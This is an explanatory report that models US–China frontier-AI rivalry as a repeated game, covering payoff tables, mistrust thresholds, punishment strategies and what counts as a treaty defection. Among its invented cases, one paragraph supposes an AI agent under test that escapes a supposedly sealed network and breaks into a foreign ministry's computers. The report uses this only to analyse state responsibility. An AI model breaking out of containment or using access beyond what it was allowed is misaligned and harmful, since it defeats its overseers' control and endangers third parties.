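# Trust Erosion and Defection Cycles Between AI Powers

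## The United States and China as players in a repeated game

The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and each controls something the other needs to build them. Their governments compete for the lead while also holding talks about dangers they both face. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe this relationship as a repeated game, in which two players meet again and again and each player either keeps to some limit or breaks it at every meeting. Scholars of international relations have long described arms races this way. The same models help explain how trust between two AI rivals breaks down, and why it can stay broken even when both would prefer otherwise.

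An AI power here means a state that can build frontier AI or block others from building it. A few smaller states qualify because they can block others. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*, American restrictions keep its newer machines out of China. But only the United States and China can do both on a large scale, so they are the players in this game.

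### The moves

A country cooperates through restraint, which means keeping to a limit that both countries have agreed to or understand to be in force. It defects when it breaks such a limit for its own advantage.

A limit could apply to development itself, such as a cap on what laboratories may train or a test that a system must pass before release. No such limit binds the two countries, and neither government seems eager for one. American AI companies called in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow frontier development, and the idea was poorly received in China, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

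Export controls are already in daily use. The United States decides which chips Chinese firms may buy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the best chip available to them under license is Nvidia's H200, and that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to tighten access further, including access to chips in overseas data centers where Chinese firms rent computing power. China has similar leverage through its hold on rare earths and other critical minerals. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" controls on those exports, though this is the American account of the deal. A new control counts as a defection only if it breaks a limit, and the two governments often disagree about whether it does.

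Incident disclosure means telling the other side when an AI system has failed or done serious damage. States have a reason to avoid it, because it embarrasses them and may reveal what their systems can do. A state that promises to disclose incidents but stays silent about one is defecting, possibly without anyone noticing.

The last group of moves concerns military use of AI. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA found no mention of this agreement in the written statements from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

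As of late November 2026, the two governments have held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and have agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* put the next session on 27 November.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose the two governments have agreed to hold back some class of AI system. Each can keep or break the agreement, so there are four possible outcomes. A payoff table gives each outcome a number for how much a player likes it. The tables below show one player's payoffs, and the other player's table is the same with the roles swapped.

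The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these numbers in the computer tournaments he ran around 1980, and they have been standard ever since:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other side restrains | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own restraint | 3 | 0 |
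| Own defection | 5 | 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by going ahead. If China goes ahead, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by going ahead. Going ahead is better in both cases. The same reasoning applies to China, so both go ahead and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

In an assurance game, restraint is the best reply to restraint and defection is the best reply to defection. Its other name, the stag hunt, comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

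| Assurance game | Other side restrains | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own restraint | 1 | −0.5 |
| Own defection | 0.5 | 0 |

The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use a general version of this table. They fix mutual restraint at 1 and mutual defection at 0, write *g* for the payoff of defecting alone and −*l* for the payoff of being restrained alone, and require only that *g* be less than 1 and *l* greater than 0. Setting both letters to 0.5 gives the numbers above. (They also write D for "dovish", their cooperative move, where many texts on the prisoner's dilemma write D for "defect". Spelling out "restraint" and "defection" avoids the trap.)

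The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in whether breaking the limit has a higher payoff than keeping it when the other side keeps it. It does in the prisoner's dilemma (5 against 3) but not in the assurance game (0.5 against 1). The other payoffs rank in the same order. In both games, being restrained alone is the worst outcome, so defection is the best reply to defection. An observer therefore can't tell which game two states are in just from seeing them race.

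Which of these games the two countries are playing affects what might stop the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough, because a government that felt completely sure of its rival's restraint would still do better by cheating. Only a later penalty can deter it, and the rival can impose one only if it finds out about the cheating. In an assurance game, a government gains nothing by cheating a rival who keeps to the limit. It defects out of fear that the rival will, and evidence of the rival's intentions can relieve that fear.

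### Which game is the AI race?

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that the stag hunt is the better model. They reason that in a true race, only one party can enjoy the prize and neither can easily shut the other out of it. AI models have roughly the opposite properties, since OpenAI did shut out Chinese users, and anyone can run the openly released models of the Chinese company DeepSeek without depriving anyone else. The "stag" in their account is partly the commercial gains from developing AI to mutual advantage and partly avoiding disasters caused by mistrust, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

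As voices for the race view they name Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and regards export controls as essential to an American win; Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, who credits the controls with slowing Chinese chipmaking; and Trump. None of the three, as Babic and Wong cite them, mentions the prisoner's dilemma. Babic and Wong themselves compare a race to chicken, the game of two drivers heading for a cliff, in which the best reply to a rival who drives on is to swerve. That is an odd fit for the people they are criticizing, who do not recommend that America swerve if China drives on. Their advice is to stay ahead whatever China does, and a player should follow that kind of advice in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump put the stakes at their highest after Shenzhen: "whoever wins SI wins", in the quotation given by Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed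 To Be Autonomous’*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI.)

The argument from shareable models doesn't fully answer this. The race camp cares about being ahead, and two countries can't both be ahead even if they run the same model. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, observes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that both governments now first ask of any cooperative proposal whether it gives the other side an advantage. That habit can turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state subtracts from its own payoff some fraction *k* of its rival's. Mutual restraint is then worth 1 − *k*, and defecting alone is worth 0.5 + 0.5*k*, because the rival's loss now counts as a gain. Once *k* passes one third, defecting alone is worth more, and for any *k* between one third and 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The two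 camps could therefore agree on every fact about the benefits of AI and still disagree about the game, because one of them minds the rival's gains more.

The answer may also depend on the kind of move. Frudd quotes Bessent as separating the race, in which "we must stay ahead", from the understanding on human control of military operations, which has "nothing to do with competition". This is plausible, because neither government wants a machine to start a war by mistake, so human control looks like an assurance game, or stag hunt. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries and so gain an advantage. If speed wins battles, a country might benefit from removing human control while the other keeps it, which would make the military case more like a prisoner's dilemma too. The stag hunt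 reading looks strongest for incident disclosure, where a warning can spare both countries harm, and weakest for the pace of frontier development.

### Types and mistrust

Governments don't know each other's payoffs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model this kind of uncertainty with two types of player. A normal type has the payoffs of the assurance game. A bad type always defects, as a player with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would in a single round. Mistrust is the probability that one side assigns to the other being a bad type, and that side acts on it whether or not it is accurate.

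Suppose a normal United States puts the chance of a bad China at 0.3 and expects a normal China to show restraint. Restraint is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55, more than the 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35 from defection, so the United States shows restraint. If its mistrust rises to 0.6, restraint is worth 0.1 and defection 0.2, so it defects, though it would still like mutual restraint best. The break-even level of mistrust is 0.5 here and (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*) in general, where *g* is the payoff from defecting alone and *l* is the loss from showing restraint while the other side defects. A higher *g* lowers the break-even level. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, lowers it to one in six.

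In the model, mistrust on one side is enough to make both sides defect, because each side knows how much the other mistrusts it. If American mistrust exceeds the break-even point, China can infer that the United States will defect. China's best reply is then to defect as well, even if China is a normal type and has no doubts about American motives.

In practice, both sides have doubts. Xiao describes a "trust deficit" in which Americans increasingly see Chinese AI development as a systemic challenge, while Chinese observers widely see a plan to contain China behind American talk of security. Sarah Beran, a former American diplomat who worked on China, told KPBS that both sides fear chokepoints and being held back. Nobody has defensibly quantified any of this. The model is useful for showing the direction of the effect when mistrust changes, but much less useful for judging whether Washington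 or Beijing is above the threshold today.

### Repetition and tit-for-tat

The United States and China choose repeatedly whether to cooperate or defect, rather than once as in the game described so far. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and planned a fourth meeting in Miami in December. Decisions on chips and minerals also come up between summits. Repetition changes the calculation because a state that defects must then deal with the other's response.

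The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and the same payoff a round later is worth 2.43. A low discount factor can reflect impatience or a suspicion that there won't be a next round.

The best-known strategy for repeated games is tit-for-tat, in which a player starts with restraint and then copies the other side's last move. Suppose China plays tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and the discount factor is 0.9. If the United States always shows restraint, it gets 3 in every round, for a total of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. If it always defects, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 14. It could also alternate, defecting in one round and showing restraint in the next while China retaliates,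 which yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of about 26. Constant restraint is therefore the best of the three. With a discount factor of 0.5, however, restraint yields 6 and alternation about 6.7. Alternation yields more than restraint whenever the discount factor is below two thirds, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters defection.

Belief in a winner-takes-all race raises the prize for defecting and also makes future rounds matter less. If one side's victory would end the contest, retaliation after that point is no threat, so each government has reason to discount the future heavily as the race nears its end. Two normal states in an assurance game are less exposed to this problem because, if they trust each other, restraint is already their best move in a single round.

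Repetition also helps mistrustful states because they can find out the other side's type at a small loss relative to the possible gains. A state that plays tit-for-tat in the assurance game against a bad type loses 0.5 in the first round and defects from then on. Against a normal type that also plays tit-for-tat, it gains 1 in every round. A state may therefore sensibly open with restraint even when it mistrusts the other side too much to do so in a one-off game. Xiao's account suggests that this logic may appeal less in Beijing than in Washington. She writes that Western security thinking treats trust as something that rules and transparency can build over time, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a precondition for cooperation. Opening with restraint also works only if each side can see what the other actually did, because under tit-for-tat a single misread act can set off a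 long run of retaliation.

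## What counts as a defection

A government that plays tit-for-tat has to decide after every round whether the other side kept to the limit or broke it. A state's actions don't come labeled as cooperation or defection, as moves in a payoff table do, so the government needs a test to tell them apart.

A state defects when its own act exceeds an agreed or mutually understood limit in force at the time, and it means to gain by doing so. The basic legal test does not consider motive. Under the UN International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001), a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it, including an omission, breaches one of its international obligations.

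A government that breaks a legal obligation by mistake has still broken the law, but this report does not count the mistake as a defection. Motive matters in game theory because a player uses the other's last move to predict the next one, and a mistake is poor evidence that the other player will cheat later. Some defections also break no law, since two leaders can reach an understanding that guides both governments without creating any legal obligation.

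### Acts that resemble a defection

Many hostile acts break no limit. Lawyers call this retorsion, which a United Nations commentary describes as "unfriendly" conduct that is consistent with the state's obligations. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives a Cold War example. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defenses. Without it, the Soviet Union could lawfully have built a defensive system, and Washington would have replied with its own system or some other limited move. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have damaged relations on every subject, perhaps for years.

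A state can also leave an agreement without breaking it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980) lets a party leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. American–Soviet arms treaties let a party withdraw on short notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. Using such a clause raises no question of violation, as Chayes and Chayes note, though it may weaken the arrangement. A state that repudiates a treaty on grounds the convention does not recognize commits a material breach, as does one that violates an essential provision.

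The victim of a material breach of a two-party treaty may suspend or end the treaty. Under FCDO's text, it must first notify the other party of its reasons and, except in special urgency, allow at least three months for objections. An injured state may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they did not respond to an earlier wrong. According to a United Nations commentary, countermeasures must, among other conditions, be proportionate and either temporary or reversible. Both excuses require a real earlier breach, so a state that drops its restraint because it sincerely but wrongly believes its rival cheated has no legal excuse. In game-theoretic terms, its act is still a withdrawal, which means ending or suspending one's own restraint after coming to believe that the other side has defected.

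An implementation error is a breach that a state commits unintentionally, as when a ministry misreads a threshold. According to the Centre for International Law text, even an official who ignores instructions acts for the state when acting in an official capacity. Force majeure excuses a state only if an irresistible force or unforeseen event made compliance materially impossible, and it doesn't apply if the state helped cause the situation or had accepted the risk. A state may therefore owe amends for an error that reveals little about its intentions.

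Companies train most frontier models, which further complicates deciding what counts as a defection. The same articles treat a company's conduct as the state's only if the company is exercising governmental authority that the law gives it, the company is acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or the state later adopts the conduct as its own. But a state that has promised to prevent something can be in breach even when a private party does it. Such promises are hard to keep. Chayes and Chayes point out that Iraq's nuclear weapons program drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two countries that presumably had as much will and ability to control such exports as any.

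### The baseline

All of these judgments compare an act with a baseline, which may be a text, a shared understanding, or an expectation that only one side holds.

A text is the firmest of the three, but negotiators often settle a dispute with a phrase that each party can read its own way. The Vienna Convention (FCDO's text) requires a treaty's words to be read by their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It also gives weight to later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on the meaning.

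A baseline can shift through practice without anyone announcing the change. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of a country's territory. As Chayes and Chayes recount, the Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometers from the border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this lack of response encouraged the Soviets to build the next one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometers from the nearest border. The United States accused the Soviet Union of arms-control violations every year, and Chayes and Chayes consider Krasnoyarsk the only charge that a detached observer could not have disputed.

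The Reagan administration checked its missile-defense tests against detailed internal rules and concluded that they complied with the treaty, usually because the devices were too weak to count as "components" of a defensive system. The rules may have been sincere, but they were secret, so they could not serve as a shared baseline. Outsiders also could not necessarily observe how weak the devices were. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis.

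One side's expectation doesn't by itself limit what the other side may do, but the parties can agree to protect expectations. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites a clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) that let a member complain about losing an expected benefit "whether or not" the measure responsible conflicted with the agreement. Without such a clause, a disappointed government has no breach to point to, but it may still grow more mistrustful because it acts on its own view of what the other side promised.

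### How often is a breach deliberate?

Chayes and Chayes think states rarely set out to violate a treaty. They attribute most non-compliance to ambiguous language, limited capacity, and treaties that require changes that take years, so that a state can look non-compliant while it is still making them. Limited capacity affected the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. Four years after countries signed it, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove a general tendency to comply, but they adopt it as a working assumption. They compare treaties to speed limits, which communities let drivers exceed by a few miles an hour.

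Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but dispute what follows from it. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them from orchestras whose rehearsals the board has cut, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music. States may likewise choose to sign treaties that require little of them. The measure that matters is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, an American–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, had little depth. Downs and colleagues report that it left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. The more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s capped converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, and two American ones came closer to 36,000. Japan broke the treaty systematically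 and often in secret.

Their model shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen.

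The prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier give a similar result. Suppose that after a defection both states defect for a fixed number of rounds and then return to restraint. The defector gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each punishment round (1 instead of 3). With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses 1.8 from one punishment round, which is too little to deter defection, and 3.42 from two, which is enough. If the prize for defecting alone rises from 5 to 10, deterrence takes five rounds, and if it rises above 21, no punishment is long enough. On the winner-takes-all view of the AI race, the prize could be that high.

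The historical evidence for this view is less clear than the model. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and a later treaty, START, cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, both without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues doubt that these agreements were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system needed for comparison no longer exists. But the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range treaty in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed, so the collapse can't explain their decision to sign.

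Both camps also claim the same success. Limits on the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea worked badly from 1954 to 1978. Regulators then required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance came close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes stress that authorities could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Since easier inspection and heavier penalties came together, we can't tell from this case which of them raised compliance.

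Chayes and Chayes would respond to a suspected breach by first asking for an explanation and testing it. As its excuses run out, the suspected state must either comply or break the rule openly, and they say even powerful states find open defiance very uncomfortable. The Soviets long maintained that their radar at Krasnoyarsk tracked objects in space. Washington stayed in the treaty but linked the issue to progress on future agreements, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. Downs and colleagues would want a credible penalty at least as large as the cheater's gain. They think the penalty need not match the harm to the victim, which is hard to reconcile with the legal rule that countermeasures be proportionate. In AI, the cheater's gain from a secret lead might far exceed any harm the victim could demonstrate at the time.

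The better response to an apparent violation probably depends on the depth of the agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would do anyway. When an incident report is late, it is reasonable to ask why, because a government gains fairly little by sending it late. A cap on frontier training would be deep, and a good record of incident reporting would be weak evidence that either country would respect the cap. Limited capacity is also a poor excuse for two states this rich, except where compliance requires them to control private companies.

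### Five invented cases

Suppose the United States tightens its chip controls during talks on military AI at which nobody has mentioned chips, and China calls this a betrayal. On these facts the control is a hostile act but not a defection, because no limit on chip controls was in force. A fair observer would still check any joint statement or agreed minutes, and ask whether the negotiators had promised to take no new hostile steps during the talks. If both governments had held back new controls during every earlier round and had told each other so, they may have had a shared understanding. They probably had none if China had tightened its own mineral controls during the same talks.

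A secret training run comes closest to a plain defection. Suppose both states have agreed in writing to a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model, and a Chinese government laboratory secretly uses three times as much. Even if the other side learns of this, judging it requires knowing how the agreement counts computing power and what the laboratory's staff and their superiors believed. The excess may be allowed if the agreement covers only initial training and the laboratory used the extra computing power in later stages, or if the agreement limits each run rather than each model and the laboratory split the work into several runs below the ceiling. If the laboratory miscounted, it made an implementation error, but falsified logs would rule out that explanation. Secrecy alone doesn't show that the run was a defection, since states keep plenty of lawful work secret.

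In the third case, a Chinese firm sends millions of questions to an American company's model and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The firm may have broken the American company's terms of use, but those terms don't bind the Chinese government. To call this a Chinese defection, an observer would need evidence that officials ordered or directed the copying, or that the government later adopted it as its own. The copying would also need to have broken a limit. Neither a subsidy to the firm nor a benefit to China proves that officials ordered the copying. The judgment could change if China had promised to stop such copying. The observer would then ask when the government learned of it, what powers it had over the firm, and whether it used them.

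Suppose an American laboratory is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human direction, on a network that the staff believe is sealed. The agent breaks out and enters computers at a Chinese ministry. Legal responsibility depends largely on whether the laboratory belongs to the government or to a company. If it belongs to the government, the United States may be responsible even though the staff had orders to prevent this. The 2001 articles cover persons and entities rather than software, so a lawyer would examine what the staff did and failed to do. A plea of force majeure would be weak if earlier tests had revealed the danger. To judge intent, which is a separate question, the observer would want the agent's instructions, the test records, and an account of how quickly the staff stopped the agent and what happened to any data it took. Even if the break-in was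 an accident, hiding it would break any promise to disclose incidents.

Finally, suppose a treaty allows exit on six months' notice with a statement of reasons. The United States gives notice, keeps to the limit for six months, and starts a larger training run the next day. This is not a defection. The observer should check that the stated reasons meet any conditions in the exit clause, and that the United States didn't break the limit before giving notice or start the run early. Exit would not erase an earlier breach, because under the Vienna Convention (FCDO text), ending a treaty does not affect the legal situation already created by carrying it out. China may reasonably take the prompt start as evidence of what the United States wanted all along, and trust it less, but it can't fairly call the exit cheating.

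## Why a cooperative state may withdraw after a defection

In a reversed version of the secret training run case, an American government laboratory appears to have used three times the computing power that a written agreement allows. China has kept to the ceiling and must decide whether to continue. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked the general question in 1961, "after detection—what?" As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé thought that even very good inspections would not deter a government that expected to withstand the other side's response.

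After the United States defects, China might withdraw to punish it so that cheating brings no advantage, because China now trusts the United States less, or because China fears the consequences of holding back alone. One announcement can mix all three motives, but they rest on different premises and call for different kinds of withdrawal.

### Punishment

In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States will keep to the ceiling only if it expects a later penalty for breaching it. There is no world government to impose that penalty, but China can impose it by dropping its own restraint. So if China wants the ceiling to hold, it must be ready to withdraw after a breach, and Washington must know this. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could retaliate by shooting down the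 other's.

The harshest threat of this kind is permanent retaliation, in which China holds back until the United States defects once and then defects in every later round. The lecture notes *Repeated Games* call this strategy grim trigger and work through it with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0). Write *d* for the discount factor. Constant restraint gives the United States 3 in every round, for a total of 3 / (1 − *d*). Cheating gives it 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when

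3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so the discount factor must be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the cheater gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round. Discounted to the present, those losses are 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., which also adds up to 2.

Tit-for-tat deters the United States only if the US discount factor is at least two thirds, so permanent retaliation can deter states that care less about the future. Unconditional restraint deters nobody, because the United States could cheat and get 5 in every round instead of 3. Permanent retaliation requires a higher discount factor if the agreement is worth less or cheating takes longer to discover. The minimum is 0.75 if mutual restraint is worth only 2, and 0.71 if China needs an extra round to notice the cheating, so that the United States gets 5 twice.

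Experiments only partly support this theory. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from many repeated prisoner's dilemmas and finds that people cooperate more often when the theory says cooperation can be sustained. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2007) reports earlier experiments in which cooperation fell with experience in games where it could not be an equilibrium, but did not always rise in games where it could. Cooperation also did not always arise when the games met a stricter condition called risk dominance. Roughly, this condition requires that restraint still be the better choice for a player who thinks the other is as likely to defect forever as to play grim trigger. With the payoffs above, it raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.6. Subjects did learn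 to cooperate when the payoff from cooperation was high enough and the future mattered enough. Governments may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but a treaty that only just meets the 0.5 condition looks fragile.

Punishing a defection can also hurt the punisher. With a discount factor of 0.9, a return to mutual restraint after the American breach would be worth 30 to China, while permanent mutual defection would be worth 10. Both governments would then want to cancel the punishment, and if Washington foresees this, it may not believe the threat. But China bears this loss only if the United States is willing to return to restraint. If the United States would keep cheating regardless, China does better by withdrawing, which gives it 1 per round instead of 0.

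*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) distinguishes military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. Iklé expected restoration alone to deter poorly, because a cheater gains if nobody notices and is otherwise back where it started. To deter cheating effectively, he thought, the injured state had to show that it was ready to go further and make a "double sacrifice", accepting both higher defense spending and the risk of a faster arms race.

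Iklé's argument seems too pessimistic about agreements that both sides value. Permanent retaliation in the payoff table is only restoration, since it returns both states to the 1 they would get without an agreement. It still deters a patient cheater, who would get 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The argument applies better to a cheater who gets little from the agreement. If mutual restraint is worth only 1.5 to the United States, for example, the discount factor required to deter it from cheating rises to 0.875.

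A proportionate suspension can often deter cheating as well as permanent retaliation does, with a smaller loss to the state that imposes it. At a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection are enough. They reduce China's payoff by 3.8 compared with an immediate return to restraint, while permanent retaliation reduces it by 20. Even at a discount factor of 0.55, three rounds are enough. The case for a long punishment is stronger when the gain from cheating is large and the rival is impatient. If a state gets 10 from cheating while the other cooperates, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the necessary punishment from five rounds to ten, and a suspension that long may be hard to distinguish from permanent withdrawal.

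A state can also punish a defection without withdrawing. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator in the 1990s nuclear crisis with North Korea, said sanctions were important in getting its leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. But North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so whatever the sanctions achieved did not last. Iklé had expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones.

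### Belief

China might also withdraw even if it has no hope of deterring anyone. A bad type, which always defects, is more likely than a normal type to produce evidence of a breach, so such evidence should make China mistrust the United States more. In an assurance game, China should withdraw if its mistrust rises above the break-even level.

The formula for that level, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive, comes from weighing two possible losses. Defecting against a faithful partner costs China 1 − *g*, because it gets *g* instead of 1, and trusting an unfaithful one costs it *l*. If *m* is China's mistrust, restraint is at least as good when

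(1 − *m*)(1 − *g*) ≥ *m* × *l*.

Solving for *m* gives the limit, (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*), which equals 0.5 with the payoffs in the earlier table.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the amount by which one apparent defection should raise mistrust. Suppose China starts with mistrust of 0.2, so that among 100 governments that look exactly like the American one to Beijing, 20 are bad types and 80 are normal. All 20 bad types defect, and in the model China never mistakes a defection for restraint. If it misreads restraint as defection 5 percent of the time, 4 of the 80 normal governments will also appear to defect. So 20 of the 24 apparent defectors are bad types, and China's mistrust should rise to 0.83. Holding back is now worth −0.25 and defecting 0.08, so withdrawal is rational.

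If China misreads restraint 30 percent of the time, 24 normal governments appear to have defected. The 20 bad types then make up less than half of the 44 apparent defectors, so mistrust rises only to 0.45. Restraint is worth 0.32 and defection 0.27, so China should keep cooperating. The same apparent breach justifies withdrawal in one case but not the other, even though China starts with the same opinion of the United States in both.

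Better monitoring doesn't always protect an innocent state. In this example, China withdraws after an apparent defection as long as its error rate is below 25 percent. An innocent United States therefore loses China's restraint 5 percent of the time when the error rate is 5 percent, and 24 percent of the time when it is 24 percent. At 26 percent, the United States never loses it, because China no longer trusts its evidence enough to act. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note this "so-so signals are worst" effect, which they credit to later work by Fearon. But if China ignores poor evidence, it also stays when the United States really has cheated.

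China's decision also depends on how much mistrust it starts with. If its mistrust began at 0.4, a report with an error rate of 30 percent would raise it to 0.69, and China would withdraw. If it began at 0.01, even a report with an error rate of 5 percent would raise it to only 0.17, and China would stay. Two reasonable governments could therefore see the same satellite images and disagree about what to do.

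Error rates also vary by weapon. Iklé argued that a violation should dispel doubts about the violator's aggressive intent, but he was writing mainly about a ban on nuclear tests. Roberts considers the line between testing and not testing fairly clear, whereas biological weapons treaties permit defensive work that can be hard to distinguish from offensive work. Limits on AI training are probably more like the biological case, since a laboratory can use the same computers for permitted and forbidden work. When China estimates how often an innocent state would look guilty, it should also count implementation errors, because a laboratory that miscounts its computing power can leave the same evidence as one that cheats.

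The example fits a new limit better than an old one. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a bad type never shows restraint, and no type ever changes. Once China had correctly seen the United States hold back, it could therefore dismiss any later apparent defection as a misreading. Real governments change, and some keep to a limit only while doing so is easy. A record of compliance should make China slower to suspect cheating, but it can't rule cheating out.

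### Protection

China may also need to act before it knows what happened. If the United States is cheating, China loses ground in each round that it holds back alone, and some of that loss may be permanent. When the possible loss is large enough, China should withdraw even if it thinks the United States is probably innocent. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) makes the related point that peace treaties leave states open to later opportunism when nobody can enforce them.

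The big advantage of staying is that China keeps the trust of an innocent partner. To compare the risks of staying and leaving, take the assurance game with a discount factor of 0.9 and suppose that China will learn the truth after one more round whatever it does. If the United States is innocent, staying gives China 1 in every round, for a discounted total of 10. If China instead leaves and trust never recovers, it gets 0.5 now and nothing later, so it loses 9.5 by leaving in error. If the United States is guilty and China stays, China loses whatever it gives up by being restrained alone for that round. Permanent exit is the better choice when *m* times that loss is greater than (1 − *m*) times 9.5.

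A suspension is easier to repair. Suppose an innocent United States would answer it by suspending its own restraint for one round, after which both would return. China would then get 0.5 now, 0 in the next round and 1 in every round after that, for a total of 8.6. A mistaken suspension therefore costs 1.4 instead of 9.5. The table shows how large the loss from one round of being restrained alone must be before leaving beats staying:

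| China's mistrust | Loss that justifies permanent exit | Loss that justifies suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 38 | 5.6 |
| 0.45 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 0.28 |

In the original assurance game, this loss is 0.5. With mistrust of 0.83, a loss of that size justifies suspension but not permanent exit. Withdrawal looked more attractive in the Bayes example because Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that players care only about the current round and so have no future trust to lose. On the same evidence, a patient China should leave for good only if the loss were nearly four times as large.

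A loss can reach that size if the lead gained in one round lasts. At a discount factor of 0.9, falling behind by 0.2 in every round from now on adds up to 2, more than the 1.9 in the table. This could happen if the forbidden training run produced a model that sped up the American laboratory's later research. Patience doesn't reduce this danger, because a state that cares more about the future loses more from a lasting disadvantage.

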